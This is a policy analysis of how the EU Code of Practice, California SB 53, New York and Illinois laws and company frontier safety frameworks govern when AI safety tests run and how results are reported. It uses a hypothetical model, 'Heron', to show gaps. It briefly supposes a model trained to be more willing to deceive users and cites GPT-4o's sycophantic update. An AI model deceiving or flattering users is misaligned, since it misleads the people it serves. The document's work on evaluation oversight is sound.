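The Code provides for two levels of testing. Throughout a model's life, the developer runs quick tests at trigger points it chooses, which can be based on time, computing power, stage of development or user access (Measure 1.2). It must justify these points in a written framework (Measure 1.1) and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy (Measure 1.4). If Heron's developer had promised a test every two months, the Office could ask about a missing one. A developer must also complete a full risk assessment before the model goes on sale. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate, so some results may be months old.

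The developer then sends the AI Office a model report. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires this report to describe the versions on sale and how their risks and safeguards differ (Measure 7.1). The report must also contain all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation (Measure 7.3). Random samples prevent the developer from showing only flattering examples, but five are too few to estimate a failure rate. If Heron fails on 2% of prompts, five random answers will contain no failure about 90% of the time, though the Office can ask for more.

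Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the report after release when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The examples include further training, new tools, larger computing budgets, serious incidents and better testing methods. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model. Heron's web search and its January training are changes of this kind. The loosened filter isn't among the examples, but it would count if the September report had relied on the strict filter.

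The developer must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code's criteria.

The AI Office can accept a report up to 15 business days after the deadline if it thinks the developer is acting in good faith (Measure 7.7). The developer must send an interim report without delay, but that report only has to explain why the developer went ahead and how the model changes the wider risks. It doesn't have to include the evaluation results, so customers could use a model for three weeks before the Office saw the results.

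The public learns less than the Office does. Developers have to publish a summary only as far as it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it (Measure 10.2). None of the reporting measures specifically requires developers to give the date of each test.

### Later gains and outside evaluators in the Code

The Code also requires a safety margin that accounts for improvements after the assessment, weak elicitation and ways around the safeguards (Measure 4.1). Under Appendix 3.2, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), elicitation must also match the capabilities of likely attackers and the model's expected use.

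The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. If Heron scores 40% on a hacking test and its developer has set the limit at 50%, the margin is ten points. In the AI Security Institute's hacking test, the largest relative gain from a bigger computing budget was 59%. A gain of that size would raise Heron's score to about 64%, so a ten-point margin would be too small.

Before release, independent evaluators must test the model unless an exemption applies (Appendix 3.5). After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, that version's written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards (Measure 3.5). The developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, and it can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

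This access could do more than the report to prevent gaming, because evaluators who can query the model at any time don't have to announce their test dates, and they test the version that customers use. But the developer selects the evaluators, using criteria it has published, and "adequate number" is undefined. The developer also doesn't have to provide this access for a risk on which the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

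### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a safety framework under Business and Professions Code § 22757.12(a). When they release a new or "substantially modified" model, they must also publish a transparency report (§ 22757.12(c)). This report summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The act doesn't say when the assessments must take place, and the report doesn't have to identify the checkpoint tested.

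SB 53 comes closer to setting a fixed interval for models a company uses internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set themselves (§ 22757.12(d)). The public doesn't automatically see these summaries.

Fines can reach $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework (§ 22757.15(a)), though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. Punishing companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise little. For example, it is much harder to catch a developer missing a test if it committed to testing "as appropriate" rather than every three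 months.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it closer to California's act, and both acts rely heavily on safety policies that developers write themselves. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

Illinois goes further by requiring audits, which are due to begin in 2028. Under § 10(d) of SB 315, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, large developers must hire a third party every year for an "independent audit of compliance" with § 10. Among other things, § 10 requires them to publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks (§ 10(a)(5)). A compliance audit is different from a model evaluation, so a developer with weak tests might still pass if it had described them accurately and carried them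 out as promised.

A developer can prepare for a predictable annual audit if the auditor looks only at current practice, as banks prepared for the end of a quarter. The developer gains little by taking more care in the month of the audit if the auditor checks a full year's records.

### Company frameworks and their disappearing numbers

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve policies for each criterion would have scored 54%, so a large part of the shortfall isn't due to the difficulty of the task. The study scored written commitments, which may be stronger or weaker than what a company does in practice. It also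 found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

Several early frameworks gave numbers for when to test. Some used effective compute, which is the computing power spent on training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Anthropic's rule in the table comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). G42 is a smaller developer based in Abu Dhabi.

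| Framework | When the developer tests | Allowance for later gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2025 version | Full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning | Forecasts as part of each full evaluation |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 version | Aims to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | Warning levels low enough to leave a buffer before the next test |
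| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Before deployment, and possibly when it updates a model or has reason to think the risk has changed | Treats a one-time result as a lower bound and adds safety margins |
| G42, 2025 version | Throughout the model's life, with in-depth tests if simpler ones can't rule out a dangerous ability | Stronger elicitation in the in-depth tests |

Google DeepMind dropped the two numbers that set its testing schedule in a February 2025 revision and promised regular tests instead. A year later, Anthropic rewrote its policy around published risk reports, which it planned to issue every three to six months. Outsiders can see whether a report appeared on time, but they can't measure effective compute, so this interval is easier to check than Anthropic's old compute-based trigger. But the interval only sets when the company reports, and a report could rely on older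 tests.

G42 starts with simple tests, which saves effort on models that are clearly too weak to be dangerous. If a G42 model scores below another company's model that testers have already found to be safely under the limit, G42 presumes that its own model is too and does not run in-depth tests. A developer using such a rule could avoid the in-depth tests by running the simple ones on an early checkpoint or with little elicitation. There is no evidence that G42 has done this.

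### OpenAI's rules and the Code

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy both California's act and the EU Code, but its wording is looser than the Code's in several places. Every six months, the Code requires an updated report unless an exemption applies, while OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" its report. Under the Code, a change in the model's abilities, tendencies or tools rules out the first exemption, whereas in OpenAI's version only abilities that have "materially" changed do so.

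Suppose further training makes Heron more willing to deceive users but no more capable. The Code's first exemption wouldn't apply, so the developer would have to send the AI Office a new report at the next six-month deadline. Under OpenAI's wording, the developer could skip that update. A separate clause would still require one if the change had materially undermined the case for accepting the risks, but the developer itself would decide whether it had.

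The Code also requires signatories to run quick tests at their trigger points, whereas OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" do so. That wording comes from a published summary of the framework OpenAI prepared for the EU. The version sent to the AI Office may be more specific, but outsiders have to rely on the summary.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, the company doesn't deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model release, but this promise doesn't cover models it never releases.

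Some of these policies have changed since the December 2025 scoring. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's limits, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI now requires a safety review before internal use, which in principle prevents it from using a model for months before assessing it. OpenAI writes that it tests models and safeguards at each stage, but its announcement gives no fixed testing interval.

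The old scores are therefore out of date for at least Anthropic and OpenAI, though both companies still leave themselves a lot of discretion. According to the current policies quoted by Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind will use outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI will use them "when available and feasible".

### The rules side by side

The table compares the EU Code and California's act with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company policy written most directly to satisfy both.

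| Question | EU Code | California SB 53 | OpenAI's framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is there a fixed interval? | Updated report every six months for the most capable models, with exemptions | Summary on internal use every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | Decision every six months on whether to update the report |
| What triggers a new assessment or report? | Material changes, serious incidents, better testing methods | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Material changes, serious incidents |
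| Must the report name the version? | Yes, the versions on sale or in use | Yes, the model released | No explicit rule |
| Must the developer publish test dates? | No | No, only the release date | No |
| Must it disclose unpublished tests? | All relevant results, but only to the AI Office | No | No explicit rule |
| Who chooses the test date? | The developer, but the full assessment must come before release | The developer | OpenAI |

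Of the rules in the table, the duty to give the AI Office all relevant results protects best against selective reporting. But the developer decides what is relevant. Heron's developer might leave out the three candidates it didn't release, arguing that nobody will use them. The Office then wouldn't know that the published score was the best of four.

### Audit cards and expiry conditions

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes the audit card, a standard form for reporting how an evaluation took place. The card covers who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Auditors must also explain their choices, assumptions and limitations. The information can go in a system card instead of a separate document.

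Two of the fields deal directly with timing. One states whether the auditors will repeat the evaluation and, if so, on what date or after which event. The other lists obsolescence criteria, which are changes that would make the result out of date, such as substantial fine-tuning, changes to parts of the system or use in a new setting.

An audit card for Heron could state that the September result expires if the developer trains the weights further, adds a tool or changes the filter. The result would then have expired in October, when the developer loosened the filter, three months before it trained the weights further. A customer would know this only if the developer announced the change, so expiry conditions need a public change log, like the ones OpenAI has added to its recent system cards.

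Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how thoroughly they covered each part of the form. A report got 2 points for full information, 1 for minimal and 0 for none. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15, the lowest, for how the developer had chosen and paid the auditors. The scores measure reporting, so a badly run test could score well if the report described it fully. Some newer system cards give more detail, such as the number of days testers had.

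Audit cards would mostly reveal problems with the tests that someone decided to report. A developer that ran five tests and published one could fill in the card for that test accurately without mentioning the other four.

### Registering tests, and what medicine learned

Registration addresses that problem. Before a test begins, the developer records the model snapshot, the method, the date and the definition of a failure in a public register. If no result appears later, anyone can see that it is missing. None of the rules in the table requires registration, but OpenAI showed that it is practical by publicly registering its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before release.

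A complete register would also help readers interpret a good score by showing whether the developer tested one snapshot or tested ten and reported the best.

Medicine has used registers for more than 20 years. In 2004, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would stop publishing clinical trials that hadn't been registered before enrolling patients. A 2007 US law required many trials to report results on a public website, generally within a year of finishing.

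The best-known evidence that registration helped comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became a requirement for these trials, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Chance is very unlikely to explain such a large drop, and registration made it harder to change the main measure after seeing the results. But the study compared trials from different periods, so better standard care or other changes in research may explain part of the drop.

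Other studies found that researchers often reported different measures from the ones they had registered. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009) found that only 147 of 323 published trials had been adequately registered. In 46 of those, the main measure in the article differed from the one in the register. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading journals as they appeared. The articles left out 354 measures that the researchers had promised to report and added 357 others without saying they were new.

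Legal deadlines didn't solve the problem either. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that only 41% of the 4,209 trials due to report under the American rules had done so on time. Regulators could have imposed fines but had not. The registers made these failures measurable, since outsiders could compare what researchers had promised with what they published. Nobody can make that comparison for AI safety tests without a register.

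An AI developer could also get around a register more easily than a drug company. A trial needs patients and doctors, so a company can hardly run one in secret before registering it. Heron's developer could run a refusal test overnight, see a good score and register the same test the next morning. To prevent this, an outside body could keep a set of new prompts and release them only after registration. The developer could still try ten snapshots privately and register the best, but a lucky score on the old prompts wouldn't carry over to the new ones.

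### Where developers keep control

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each developer's framework to explain how the developer decides when a modification is large enough to require a new report (§ 22757.12(a)(6)). A narrow definition could leave out changes that users notice immediately. For example, a definition based on catastrophic risk might not have included the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

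The EU Code's use of "materially" leaves similar room for judgement. The time allowed for updating a report starts when the developer becomes aware of a reason to update. That is fair, since developers can't report what they don't know, but it lets them benefit from not finding out. If Heron's developer doesn't test the model after loosening the filter, it may not learn that the September result has expired. The Code requires tests at trigger points and monitoring after release, but these limit the problem only if the developer has chosen sensible trigger points.

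The exemption for a model that will soon have a more capable successor creates another gap. OpenAI's version applies when the company plans to release the successor in less than a month. Such plans can fail, as they did for GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer could skip updating a model's report because a successor was due in three weeks, then cancel the successor and leave the old model on sale with an outdated report. Requiring the missing report as soon as the release is cancelled or postponed would close this gap.

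### The case for flexible rules

Fixed thresholds can become outdated quickly. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The chairs who drafted the Safety and Security chapter had about 5 to 15 developers in mind, but warned in an accompanying statement that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. Regulators would then spend time on ordinary models under a rule written for the most capable ones. A threshold based on training computation can also miss a dangerous change, such as a new tool that makes an existing model much better at hacking.

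Fully testing every update would take a lot of time. If each of the five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year had needed a four-week expert assessment, the assessments would have taken 20 weeks in total. Developers might respond by saving small safety improvements for one large release, which would leave users with known faults for longer. The Code reduces this problem by requiring a new assessment only when a change undermines the case for accepting the risks, and by letting developers reuse results that are still valid.

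Companies also need to be able to improve the tests, and a rule forcing them to finish a flawed test unchanged would produce a worse result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* accepts that vague wording may be a practical response to technical uncertainty, even though it makes commitments harder to check.

These are good reasons to let developers choose and revise their methods, but they don't justify withholding the date of a test, the checkpoint used or the number of runs. Publishing those details would take little work and reveal few trade secrets. A developer that abandons a flawed test can still list it and explain what went wrong, much as American drug makers must keep a record of a failed test.
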